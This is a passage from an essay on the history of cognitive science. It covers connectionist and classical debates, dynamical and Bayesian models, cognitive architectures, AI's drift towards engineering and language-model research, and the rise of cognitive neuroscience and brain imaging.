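Paul Smolensky, a member of Rumelhart and McClelland's group, denied that the choice in the fourth line was so stark. He proposed combining each word with its role and adding the results. In a toy version, John is 2, Mary is 5, the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). "John loves Mary" is then 2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3), and "Mary loves John" is (7, 3). Half the sum of the two numbers gives the lover, and half their difference, first minus second, gives the beloved. The structure can therefore be recovered, even though neither number in the pair stands for John or Mary alone.

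Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that parts not physically present can't cause anything, so they can't explain how thought works. David Chalmers supplied a counterexample the same year by training a network to turn coded active sentences into coded passive ones without first unpacking them into words.

Kenneth Aizawa and others have pointed out that the third premise is weaker than it looks. A programmer could easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Classical theorists therefore have to add that the mind's rules apply to all names alike, and connectionists can make a similar assumption about training. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a network trained on many small invented languages could combine new words about as systematically as people do. This shows that networks can behave systematically, but not whether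 they do so by building something like internal symbols. If they do build such symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that they were right about implementation.

### Bodies, surroundings and moving fingers

Other critics thought both sides attributed too much of cognition to processes inside the head. The psychologist James Gibson argued that the light reaching an observer is rich in information about the surroundings, and that people pick up this information directly instead of reconstructing the scene step by step. Those who followed him gave up different parts of the computational theory.

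Lawrence Barsalou, who defends an *embodied* account of concepts, accepted that the mind uses representations but denied that they are abstract symbols unrelated to the senses. On his view, thinking about a hammer partly re-enacts seeing and holding one. Rodney Brooks gave a *situated* account, in which behaviour depends on constant exchange with the surroundings. He built robots whose layers of controllers connected sensors almost directly to motors, and took their success to show that intelligent action doesn't need representations in between. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins still treated cognition as computation, but argued that it doesn't have to happen in one head. He studied navigation on a large ship, where the work of computing a position is spread across several sailors, their instruments and a chart.

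Advocates of *dynamical* accounts often reject representations too, and describe behaviour with equations for continuous change. If people move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and then speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to mirror-image movement. Speeding up never causes the opposite switch. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz explained this with one equation for φ, the difference in timing between the fingers:

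dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Mirror movement corresponds to φ = 0 and parallel movement to φ = π. Near φ = π, a small deviation changes at the rate a − 4b, so it dies away only if b is greater than a/4. As the fingers speed up, b falls relative to a, and once it drops below a/4, deviations grow and parallel movement breaks down. Near φ = 0, the rate is −a − 4b, which is negative for positive a and b, so mirror movement stays stable at any speed.

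The equation explains the switch without any rule that tells the fingers when to change. It is harder to see how a similar equation would explain how someone plans next summer's holiday, since the beach isn't there to interact with and something has to stand in for it. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that the mind extends into the world but still defends representations, which seems the more sensible position.

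### What Bayesian models keep

Bayesian modellers kept far more of the old theory. They still describe the mind as computing over representations, mostly at the level at which David Marr asked what a system does and why. But they replaced fixed rules with degrees of belief, which a learner revises in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

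Suppose a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The child starts out thinking the word is nine times as likely to mean dogs in general as Dalmatians. If one dog in ten is a Dalmatian, a randomly chosen example is ten times as likely to be a Dalmatian if "fep" means Dalmatians as it is if "fep" means dogs. One example therefore multiplies the odds for "Dalmatians" by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9. Three examples multiply them by a thousand, to about 111:1. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found in 2007 that preschool children narrow a word's meaning in this way after three similar examples, but much less after one.

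Classical theories explained deduction well but learning from examples poorly, so Bayesian models were a real advance. However, the modeller chooses the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, and a flexible choice can fit almost any result. The calculations are also often too large for anyone to carry out exactly, so the model describes what a learner should conclude but not how the learner reaches that conclusion. A Bayesian could accept that the brain does this with a network or with symbols.

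### Putting the pieces back together

Newell spent much of his later career on the last of his three remedies, a single program for many tasks. He called for "unified theories of cognition" in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in a book of that title in 1990. He wanted several candidates to compete, and offered his own program, Soar, as one of them.

Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space, as Newell and Simon had treated the Tower of Hanoi. Its rules respond to whatever is in working memory. If they don't settle what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and when it succeeds it stores the solution as a new rule. It therefore learns as it works, which earlier symbolic programs had mostly failed to do. In his 1972 paper, Newell had picked 1992, his likely retirement date, as the year by which psychologists might have found the mind's essential structure.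 According to Mind Hacks in *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he worked on Soar until he died in 1992.

Any such program is also a programming language, so its users can write more than one model of the same task in it. Newell anticipated this and argued that each program commits its users to particular processing times and memory loads, and that a wide enough range of tests would show which programs were wrong.

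In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom tried to state what the surviving programs had in common. They compared Soar with John Anderson's ACT-R and Rosenbloom's Sigma. All three fitted a design with perception, action, a working memory, a long-term memory for facts and another for skills. The system selects one action in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, though many processes run in parallel within a cycle. Symbols carry numbers that record, for example, how often the system has used them, so the design allows both rules and statistics. Its supporters now call it the common model of cognition. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues found that its layout fitted patterns of brain activity across several tasks better than the alternatives they tried. A group including Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom has since proposed adding emotion to the model.

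The researchers who agree on the common model had already built cognitive architectures. Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos surveyed 84 of these architectures and found that 49 were still in development. A dynamical theorist would also reject the common model because it uses symbols.

### Three disciplines at the edge

None of these attempts at unity did much to bring in linguists, philosophers or anthropologists.

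Linguists were divided before cognitive science had a name. By the late 1960s, Chomsky was reshaping theoretical linguistics and facing a revolt by some of his followers, including George Lakoff, who refused to separate grammar from meaning. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that the linguists who worked with computer modellers were mostly rebels, and that Lakoff was prominent in the Society's early years. Chomsky took little from the other disciplines in return.

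The two sides still explain the same evidence differently. When a toddler says "Mommy eat", a generative linguist may see a rule that joins a subject to a predicate. Usage-based linguists, who think children build grammar up from phrases they hear, may see only a formula, "Mommy" plus some other word. Both sides also have their own journals, so neither needs to persuade a psychologist to accept a paper. Generative linguists have had *Linguistic Inquiry* since 1970, and the rebels' successors founded *Cognitive Linguistics* in 1990.

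Philosophers also had other venues, including the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, which dates from 1974, and the journal *Mind & Language*, from 1986. Their ideas spread further into other fields than philosophers themselves did. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch drew on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance when she showed that people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. That work is classed as psychology when contributions are counted by author. A few philosophers did collaborate directly, such as Paul Thagard, who built computer models of reasoning with two psychologists and a computer scientist. But philosophers can usually write a good paper without a laboratory or a co-author, so they have less need to join another field.

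Anthropologists' absence from cognitive science led to an open argument in 2012, when Sieghard Beller, Andrea Bender and Douglas Medin raised the deliberately provocative question in *Topics in Cognitive Science* of whether anthropology should be part of the field at all. Experimenters want controlled comparisons, while many anthropologists spend years in one community and doubt that a task means the same thing outside it. Beller and his colleagues thought good intentions alone were unlikely to reconcile the two groups.

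Clark Barrett, Stephen Stich and Stephen Laurence replied that cognitive scientists need anthropology, because testing people in one culture can't establish that a feature of thought is universal. Stephen Levinson blamed cognitive science's founding assumption that all human minds have the same architecture, which led researchers to treat variation as noise. Harvey Whitehouse and Emma Cohen wanted to assemble experts around particular problems, such as how cooperation evolved, instead of trying to reconcile disciplines. Their proposal is the most practical of the replies, and it would also allow anthropologists to stay in anthropology departments and publish there.

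### Whether disagreement caused the separation

Linguistics, philosophy and anthropology had mostly separated from cognitive science before the rival theories arrived. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, the first volume of *Cognitive Science*, from 1977, contained eight articles by computer scientists, six by psychologists and one by authors from both fields. The connectionist volumes appeared nine years later. Núñez and his colleagues suggested that these disciplines drifted away as they lost interest in the mind as a computer, but in that case their researchers should have been there at the start and left when the rival theories arrived.

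Theoretical disagreement didn't reliably drive people out of the field, either. Connectionists rejected its central doctrine but stayed, and their movement brought psychologists and computer scientists closer together. Hutchins rejected the assumption that cognition happens inside one person, but he worked in UCSD's cognitive science department. The philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn attacked connectionist networks, which drew other philosophers into a dispute about how to build models.

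Linguistics fits the other account better, since a theoretical dispute helped decide which linguists took part. Even there, the separation was probably more a reason the disagreement lasted than a result of it. Pinker and Prince had to deal with Rumelhart and McClelland's 72 verbs one by one because both sides were addressing the same readers. Generative and usage-based linguists who publish in different journals can each explain "Mommy eat" for decades without having to answer each other.

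## Why artificial intelligence turned towards engineering

AI researchers were at the centre of cognitive science when it began. Gentner (2010), in *Psychology in Cognitive Science*, recalls that the psychologists who embraced the new field thought they had a lot to learn from AI. But AI researchers increasingly stopped studying people, while the linguists and philosophers who kept their distance from cognitive science mostly went on studying how people speak and think.

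In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Research Methods in Cognitive Science*, Davies and Francis distinguish "Engineering AI", which builds intelligent agents without modelling natural ones, from "Psychological AI", which models how people or animals think. The Logic Theorist served both purposes, but Davies and Francis consider the large majority of AI research to be engineering.

### A society of their own

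AI researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1979, the year the Cognitive Science Society began. The two groups overlapped. Allen Newell, whom AAAI lists as its first president, also gave one of the main talks at the Cognitive Science Society's first conference. AAAI still describes its subject as "the mechanisms underlying thought and intelligent behavior and their embodiment in machines".

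The association held its first conference in 1980. According to *Reflections on the First AAAI Conference* (2005), the conference instantly became the leading one for AI in the United States, because the field was growing and needed an annual meeting. A researcher with a new planning program could now present it to other AI researchers, who would want to know whether it planned better than earlier programs. They might also ask whether people plan in the same way, but a paper could succeed without answering that question. The association made it easier for AI researchers to ignore psychology, but did not give them a reason to do so.

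### What customers paid for

One reason artificial intelligence turned towards engineering was that companies began to invest in expert systems in the 1980s. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate component, the inference engine, applied them. MYCIN diagnosed illnesses, and R1 worked out how to configure the Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around a billion dollars in 1985 alone.

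Newell and Anderson also used if-then rules in their models of the mind, so an expert system could look a lot like a psychological theory. But Digital needed computers whose parts fitted together, and any rule that achieved this was good, even if no technician had ever thought that way. A psychologist would have wanted to know how long the technician took and which mistakes were common, but this information was of little use to customers.

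AAAI changed along with the market. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (Stone, 1987) reported about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors at the 1986 conference. *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (Buchanan, 2005) recalls that trade shows and magazine advertising brought the association substantial income. Early conferences mixed research with applications, but the 1986 conference had separate tracks for science and engineering, and a new conference that began in 1989 accepted only applications already in use.

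AI stayed away from psychology after the expert systems boom ended, which suggests that money was not the only reason it had left. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and cost a great deal to build because somebody had to extract the rules from an expert. Investment and research funding fell in the late 1980s. According to Senator, funders then tended to favour specific applications, such as image understanding, over more general approaches to intelligence. Researchers also wanted programs that could acquire knowledge without an expert's help, which led many of them to machine learning.

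### What a benchmark counts

From the 1990s, AI researchers relied increasingly on statistical learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples. They measured progress on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Each team trained its program on some examples, ran it on others and reported how many it got right. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to identify the objects in photographs. A neural network got about 15% wrong, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers were using neural networks.

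Newell had complained that psychologists' results did not build on one another. Benchmarks solved that problem for AI, because two teams could compare their programs without agreeing on a theory. But the programs were scored only on how many answers they got right. Suppose one program labels 90% of the photographs correctly and makes its mistakes at random, while another labels 85% correctly and confuses the same animals that people confuse. The second is far more interesting to a psychologist, but the first gets the higher score.

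Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Bridging Minds and Machines* that AI has mostly pursued performance on practical tasks. Pat Langley, an AI researcher who wanted the field to return to building complete minds, made a similar diagnosis at a symposium in 2011. He blamed faster computers, quantitative measures, commercial success on narrow problems and "theorem envy", presumably a wish for proofs like those in mathematics (*Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, 2011).

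Career pressures reinforced these standards. Davies and Francis point out that a student who tests a model on people has less time to improve it, and that computer science hiring committees can see the experiments as a waste of time. Gentner says that psychologists' careers, by contrast, depend on a steady flow of experiments, which leaves little time for thinking about how the mind represents knowledge. A researcher who did both modelling and experiments properly could look slow to hiring committees in either field.

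More recently, companies have hired many AI researchers away from universities. Senator attributes the move to commercial interest and to the computing infrastructure that large models need. A company that sells a coding assistant has much more reason to care whether the code runs than whether a human programmer would have written it in the same order.

### Reviewers who wanted experiments on people

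AI researchers who still wanted to study the mind also faced resistance within cognitive science. Kenneth Forbus, an AI researcher at Gentner's university, shared her complaint that reviewers kept asking for experiments on people, which Gentner called "a degree of imperialism" on the part of some psychologists. Rosenbloom and Forbus wrote in 2019 that the Society's conference appeared to routinely reject papers that weren't tied to data from such experiments.

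Davies and Francis illustrate the problem with a fable about a world whose scholars build faster and faster cars. A student proposes a vehicle that flies. Her committee asks whether it will be faster than existing cars or grip the road better. She admits that it won't, and one member can't see how she could show that she had contributed anything.

Some early work in cognitive science described what a person needs to know, which is useful even before anyone has timed subjects in an experiment. The AI researcher Patrick Hayes, for example, wrote an account of the everyday physics of liquids that contained more than eighty statements, such as that unsupported water on a flat surface will spread out. He supposed that people rely on these statements when they rush to put a cloth in the path of a spill, though not that they could recite them.

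The reviewers had a reasonable point, though, because a program that solves a problem proves only that its method works, and people may use a different one. It makes sense to require human data for a paper about how people think, but not for one about what any thinker would need to know to do the task.

Rosenbloom and Forbus add that many psychological models would fail AI's own standard, which is that a machine running the theory must be able to do the task. Their example is Fitts's law, a formula from 1954 that predicts how long someone takes to move a pointer to a target of width W at a distance D:

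time = a + b log₂(2D/W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. Each doubling of the distance adds b to the time. The law is accurate, but nobody could use it to build a machine that moves a pointer.

These complaints date from 2010 to 2019, but AI had become a separate speciality by the late 1980s, so demands for human data are unlikely to have caused the original separation. Such demands may well have driven away some of the AI researchers who remained, since AI's share of submissions to *Cognitive Science* more than halved between the early 2000s and the late 2010s.

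### A learning rule from the animal laboratory

Ideas kept crossing between the fields even when researchers didn't. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn to expect food after a signal. In its simplest form it is:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here V is how strongly the animal expects food, r is 1 if the food comes and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.2 and food always follows the signal, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. Each step is smaller than the last because the food is less of a surprise.

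In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to sequences of events. At each moment the program predicts its future reward, then learns from the difference between that prediction and the reward it receives plus its next prediction. A chess program can then lower its rating of a position as soon as that position leads to a worse one, without waiting to lose the game. This became a central method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

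Language models also have roots in psychology. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) traces them partly to the connectionist networks of the 1980s and notes that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning. Research on animal learning, which played little part in Newell and Simon's work, has arguably contributed more to today's AI than their General Problem Solver did.

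AI researchers mostly left cognitive science but kept some of its best ideas. This exchange is weaker than the founders wanted, because an engineer can adopt a learning rule without reading anything else psychologists write.

A few collaborations between psychologists and AI researchers were closer. Gentner's theory of analogy holds that people draw analogies by matching relations rather than surface features. Students who are told that an atom is like the solar system match electrons circling a nucleus with planets circling the sun, and ignore the sun's heat. Forbus, Gentner and Brian Falkenhainer turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, in the 1980s. Gentner and Forbus were still writing about this work in 2026, and described it as a "multidecade interaction" between psychology and AI.

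### A science of every kind of mind

Rosenbloom and Forbus think cognitive science has drifted towards psychology because both now aim to understand the human mind. They would have cognitive scientists study intelligence instead, in people, animals and machines, and "in the abstract", a phrase they take from a 1993 definition by Herbert Simon and Craig Kaplan. A snail or a thermostat would count as a trivial case. AI would then be as central to the field as cognitive psychology.

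Rosenbloom and Forbus would remove computation from the definition and treat it as a research tradition, like evolutionary theory in biology, so that people who doubt that the mind computes could say so from inside the field. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of intelligence, but biologists have made progress without first defining life.

They also want the field to accept theories and applications that don't come with human data. Reviewers could judge a theory by how simple it is, how much it explains, or whether a machine can use it to do the task. Forbus's own theory of how people reason about quantities without exact numbers made predictions before the relevant data existed, and he reports that they have held up well.

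The proposal would remove a reason for rejecting AI papers, but it wouldn't give an engineer much reason to submit one, since companies and computer science departments would keep rewarding the same things. AI has since changed in a way that strengthens the case for the proposal. A programmer in 1979 could explain every step their program took, but nobody can do that for a large language model. Researchers have to experiment on the model to find out how it works, and psychologists have long experience of running experiments on minds they can't inspect directly.

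### Language models and the old partnership

Tenenbaum argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that language models interrupted a partnership between AI and cognitive science. On his account, the two fields made slow but steady progress together from the 1950s until companies bet enormous sums on training a single kind of network on more and more text. Attention shifted quickly. Senator counted two papers with large language models in their titles at AAAI's 2023 conference and 264 at its 2025 conference.

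Tenenbaum's history is more favorable than the record of submissions and conferences, which suggests that most AI researchers had left the partnership with cognitive science long before, although his own area of the field was an exception.

Tenenbaum contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". A mouse finds its way around and handles objects without language, and a child can reason about the physical world before learning to talk. Tenenbaum would therefore start with a system that builds models of its surroundings and add language afterwards. He thinks language models are so uneven because they are built in the opposite order. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on one of the hardest American mathematics contests for high school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

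By late 2026, models had improved enough to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An uneven record is therefore a poor guide to how far scaling can go. It is better evidence that the models develop differently from children, a difference that matters more to cognitive scientists than to companies.

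Tenenbaum's alternative uses language models as one component. In one experiment, his group described a table of blocks to people in words, such as tall stacks of red blocks near the centre and a few short stacks at the edge. They asked whether a bump would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. A language model translated the same description into a short program that laid out the blocks, and a physics simulation calculated which would fall. The system's answers, averaged over several translations and simulations, predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier model had predicted the answers of people who looked at pictures.

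Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary and admits that researchers still write part of the code for each subject. A newer prototype generates more of its own code. It estimates the strength of the players in a team contest, and if it is told that one of them hardly slept, it adds tiredness to its model.

Psychologists have shown a broader interest too. The June 2026 issue of Current Directions in Psychological Science (*Volume 35, Issue 3*) included eleven articles on human and machine intelligence, among them Gentner and Forbus's. APS's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* (2026) describes Melanie Mitchell's argument that a benchmark score is not enough. She wants researchers to test an AI system on new variations of a task and find out why it succeeds or fails, which would bring back questions that benchmarks had made easy to skip.

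Robert Goldstone's *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human and Machine Intelligence* lists ways AI and psychology can benefit each other. AI can suggest models of mental processes, but it can also provide practical services by analysing behaviour, preparing materials for experiments and coaching people. Psychology can offer new algorithms for AI and ways of testing it. Because the issue appeared in a psychology journal, it is better evidence of psychologists' interest in AI than of AI researchers' interest in psychology.

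### Ten million human decisions

Marcel Binz and colleagues went further in 2025 with Centaur, a language model that they trained to behave like people in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Binz's team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an existing model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They put together Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out in ordinary language, including tests of memory, learning and decision making, with over ten million decisions that people had made in them. They then trained a small set of extra numbers on Psych-101 and left the original 70 billion unchanged.

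Centaur predicted human decisions in many experiments, including some that differed from its training data. Its internal activity also came to match human brain activity more closely. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards the unified theory of cognition that Newell had wanted.

Da Pelo and colleagues think this rests on an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that two systems work in the same way because they produce the same results. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but the way an aeroplane flies doesn't explain how a bird does. Since Centaur was trained to match human choices, one would expect a close match whatever goes on inside it.

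They tested the point on the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards. A player first chooses A or B. Each option usually leads to its own second stage, but occasionally to the other option's. The player then makes another choice, which may win a reward. Suppose a player chooses A, lands by chance in B's usual second stage and wins. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose A again, while one who understands the layout will switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to that stage. People use a mix of both strategies.

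Other language models, given information about the task but not specially trained on it, matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training could also match brain activity closely.

This doesn't show that they would do as well on all 160 experiments, and Centaur's main appeal is its range. But it does undermine the inference that a model that predicts human behavior well must work the way people do. Psychologists also can't read the kind of testable claims that Newell expected of a unified theory from Centaur's 70 billion parameters. Centaur may be more useful as a benchmark, because if it predicts people's choices much better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory has missed something.

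### Subjects, instruments and theories

Wulff and Mata describe several ways cognitive scientists use language models, including as research tools and as models of thought. In one study they cite, language models and human experts were given pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one genuine and one with altered results, and had to pick the genuine one. The models were right about 80% of the time and the experts about 60%. A tool like this could help psychologists decide which experiments to run, but using a tool from AI does not reunite psychology with the field.

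Studying AI systems as subjects brings the fields closer, because developers can use what a psychologist discovers about why a model fails. But the developers can fix the fault without taking any interest in people. Tenenbaum's experiment with the blocks is nearer to the founders' idea of joint work. It needed a language model to write the programs and a psychological theory to specify what they should simulate, and its purpose was to explain human judgements.

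Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University, are wary of even this kind of partnership. In the special issue, they argue that neither field has solid foundations and that combining them creates "a perfect storm" (quoted by APS). Elsewhere, they and several colleagues have argued that AI should supply cognitive science with theoretical tools, such as formal languages, proofs and simulations. They object to the assumption that if computation can explain the mind, engineers must be able to build one in practice.

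They support this with a proof that learning humanlike behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computing required would grow beyond any practical limit as situations became more complex. But the proof concerns a method that must work for a very wide range of possible behaviour. Human behaviour is one highly structured case, and language models have already learned to reproduce much of it.

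The case for using AI to develop theories doesn't depend on that proof. A cognitive scientist can write a theory as a program to find out whether it is consistent and what it predicts, whatever AI companies manage to build. The psychologists who learned to program at RAND in the summer of 1958 wanted computers for much the same reason.

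## Whether cognitive neuroscience absorbed the project

Neuroscientists were moving closer to cognitive science while AI researchers were leaving it. Most cognitive scientists of the 1970s put off studying the brain because they thought the same mental process could run on many kinds of hardware. Cognitive neuroscientists, who study how brain mechanisms carry out mental functions, think the mechanisms and functions have to be studied together. Piccinini writes in *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* that they have explained so much that mainstream cognitive psychology and cognitive science "are being absorbed" into their field.

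### From a taxi to a society

Ochsner and Kosslyn (2013), in *Introduction to The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Neuroscience*, trace the name "cognitive neuroscience" to a taxi ride in New York in the late 1970s, when George Miller was on his way to dinner with Michael Gazzaniga. Gazzaniga was a neuroscientist known for his work on patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's halves. The *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* began in 1989, and the Cognitive Neuroscience Society held its first meeting in 1994.

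For some years, cognitive neuroscience was a field in little more than name. A psychologist and a pair of neuroscientists wrote separate reviews of the research on attention for a book published in 1986. Bruer (2009) found in *Can We Talk?* that one review cited 93 authors and the other 135, with only four cited in both.

In 1989 the James S. McDonnell Foundation of St Louis and the Pew Charitable Trusts of Philadelphia committed $12 million to a three-year programme to bring the fields together. Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that more than a dozen universities were competing for six grants of $1.2 million each. The Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* later listed eight winners, so the centres received $9.6 million of the total. The foundations also offered individual researchers $30,000 a year and, according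 to Dupont in *New Funding for Cognitive Neuroscience*, preferred projects that needed at least two subfields.

The Sloan Foundation's grants had mainly encouraged researchers in different disciplines to talk to each other. The La Jolla centre, shared by UCSD, the Salk Institute and the Scripps Clinic, used its grant to support eight graduate students and four postdoctoral researchers, who could learn both fields before they had a career to protect in either.

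### What a scanner measures

Before brain imaging, researchers who wanted to link a mental function to a part of the human brain mostly had to study people with brain damage. This evidence is hard to interpret because an injury often affects several areas and the brain may reorganise itself afterwards. In the late 1980s researchers began to use positron emission tomography (PET) to study brain activity in healthy people while they were thinking. They injected a mildly radioactive tracer and detected where the blood carried it.

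Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which followed in the early 1990s, needs no injection. It detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels deliver more oxygen within seconds than the neurons use. Haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the signal rises as fresh blood replaces it. The scanner measures this signal in cubes a few millimetres wide, each containing a great many neurons, and the signal peaks about five seconds after the activity. An experimenter can therefore learn which regions were more active during a task, but not the order of events within a half-second decision.

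Psychologists and neuroscientists needed each other to use brain scanners well. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, point out that cognitive psychologists had only reaction times and errors to work with, so they had become good at designing tasks that isolate one mental process. Neuroscientists borrowed these tasks to find out what particular brain structures contribute to behaviour. Both groups could use the results, since one scanning session produces reaction times as well as images.

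### From "cake" to "eat"

One of the first studies of this kind came from Washington University in St Louis, which had received $5.5 million from the McDonnell Foundation in 1980 for research on higher brain function, according to WashU's *Empowering a community*. In 1988 the neuroscientist Steven Petersen, the cognitive psychologist Michael Posner and their colleagues used PET to study how people process single words. They adapted a method that the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders had applied to reaction times in the 1860s. Each task added one step to the previous one, so subtracting the previous task's scan should leave the activity from the added step.

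| Task | Example | Task to subtract | What should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a noun | See "cake" | Look at a mark on the screen | Seeing a word |
| Repeat the noun | Say "cake" | Look at a noun | Saying a word |
| Give a verb that goes with it | Say "eat" | Repeat the noun | Using the word's meaning |

In an invented example, blood flow in part of the left frontal lobe might be 50 units when people look at the mark, 50 when they look at a noun, 51 when they repeat it and 56 when they supply a verb. Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 1 and 5, so this region appears to do something needed to find a verb but not to repeat a noun. Petersen and colleagues found a pattern of this sort and inferred that the region was involved in processing meaning.

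That last step depends on a theory of the task. Someone who answers "eat" to "cake" has used the word's meaning, but has also chosen among "eat", "bake" and "cut". In 1997 Sharon Thompson-Schill and colleagues compared nouns that suggest one obvious verb, as "scissors" suggests "cut", with nouns that suggest several. People use meaning in both cases, but the region was more active when there were several verbs to choose from, which suggests that it helps people choose. The 1988 study could therefore have mislabeled the region even if its measurements were accurate.

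### The case for a second revolution

Boone and Piccinini think that cognitive neuroscience is replacing cognitive science as its founders conceived it. They start from the old reason for ignoring the brain:

1. A programmable computer runs many programs on the same hardware, so one can understand a program without studying the circuits.
2. Psychologists can study the mind separately in this way if the brain is a computer of that kind.
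3. Whether it is one is a question about the brain, so psychologists can't answer it without neuroscience.
4. The evidence so far suggests that neurons don't, in general, compute digitally, as such a computer does.
5. So the computer analogy gives psychologists no licence to ignore the brain.

Boone and Piccinini replace separate levels for mind and brain with mechanisms nested inside mechanisms. In their sketch of vision, single cells respond to lines at a particular angle, columns of these cells help detect edges, and the area made up of the columns computes the boundaries of objects. Later areas use these boundaries to represent whole objects. Each level explains the one above it, and most levels compute something, so there is no dividing line between psychology and mere hardware.

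This proposal is less drastic than it may sound. Boone and Piccinini don't want to explain thought by molecules alone, because a molecule matters only through the circuits it belongs to. They keep representation and computation but drop the idea that the brain computes with language-like symbols. *From symbols to icons* treats the changing view of representation as an important part of the revolution. According to the paper, neuroscientists increasingly think that a representation shares the structure of what it represents, as a map does.

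Others would rather keep the division of labour, with psychologists and linguists working out what the mind does and neuroscientists finding out how the brain does it. Jerry Fodor granted that the mind is somewhere north of the neck and asked, "What exactly turns on knowing how far north?" A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* is also unpersuaded by the focus on neurons in Piccinini's later book, *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, and points out that linguists explain people's judgements about sentences by those people's tacit knowledge of a grammar, often without saying how the brain stores it.

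Boone and Piccinini's argument doesn't refute the reviewer's point. Psychologists aren't entitled to assume that the brain is irrelevant, but it doesn't follow that every good explanation has to mention it. The practical question is whether facts about the brain ever help researchers choose between two psychological theories.

### Choosing between theories with a scanner

In 2006 Max Coltheart, who wants psychology at the centre of cognitive science, set a test for whether brain imaging had helped decide between psychological theories. He asked for a case in which one theory predicts a certain imaging result, a rival predicts the opposite, and somebody has done the experiment. The result had to give a good reason to prefer one theory, but it didn't have to settle the matter. He concluded that none of the cases he had examined passed.

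In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), Coltheart argued that researchers who want to locate a mental process must first define it, so they rely on a psychological theory without testing it. He also described a "consistency fallacy", the mistake of treating an image that fits a theory as evidence for it when no other image would have counted against it.

Ochsner and Kosslyn offer the dispute over mental imagery as a counterexample. Kosslyn and his allies held that people who picture an object use a representation laid out in space. Their opponents thought that the picture-like quality was a by-product that played no part in the thinking. In 1978 John Anderson offered a proof that behavioural data alone could not settle the dispute. Brain-imaging studies then found that picturing an object usually activates early visual areas, where neighbouring patches of cortex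 correspond to neighbouring points in the visual field. Picturing something larger activated patches that respond to larger objects in ordinary vision.

By Coltheart's test, this evidence isn't quite enough. The opponents hadn't predicted that these areas would be inactive during imagery, since a by-product can show up on a scan too. A later experiment comes closer, in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the same areas briefly, and people became worse at both imagery and seeing. If the activity played no part in imagery, disrupting it should have made no difference. A determined opponent can still reply that the pulses disrupt everything those cells do, not only the picture-like layout. Kosslyn was a leading party to the dispute, but he and Ochsner claim only that the burden of proof has shifted, which seems fair.

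Ochsner and Kosslyn's other example is the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories of events after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes. His case helped convince psychologists that people have several memory systems. But the evidence came from an injury and its effects on behaviour, so it supports the value of neuroscience in general more than the value of brain scanning.

Henson, a neuroscientist who has defended imaging against Coltheart, is more worried about an assumption they both accepted for the sake of argument, that mental functions correspond systematically to brain structures. In *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories*, Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher suggest using brain activity that marks a known process to test whether people use that process in a new task. For example, if a region responds to faces and hardly anything else, activity there while someone's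 eyes are shut suggests that they are imagining a face. The strength of the inference depends on how specialised the region is, and the region that responded to "cake" turned out to be a poor marker of meaning.

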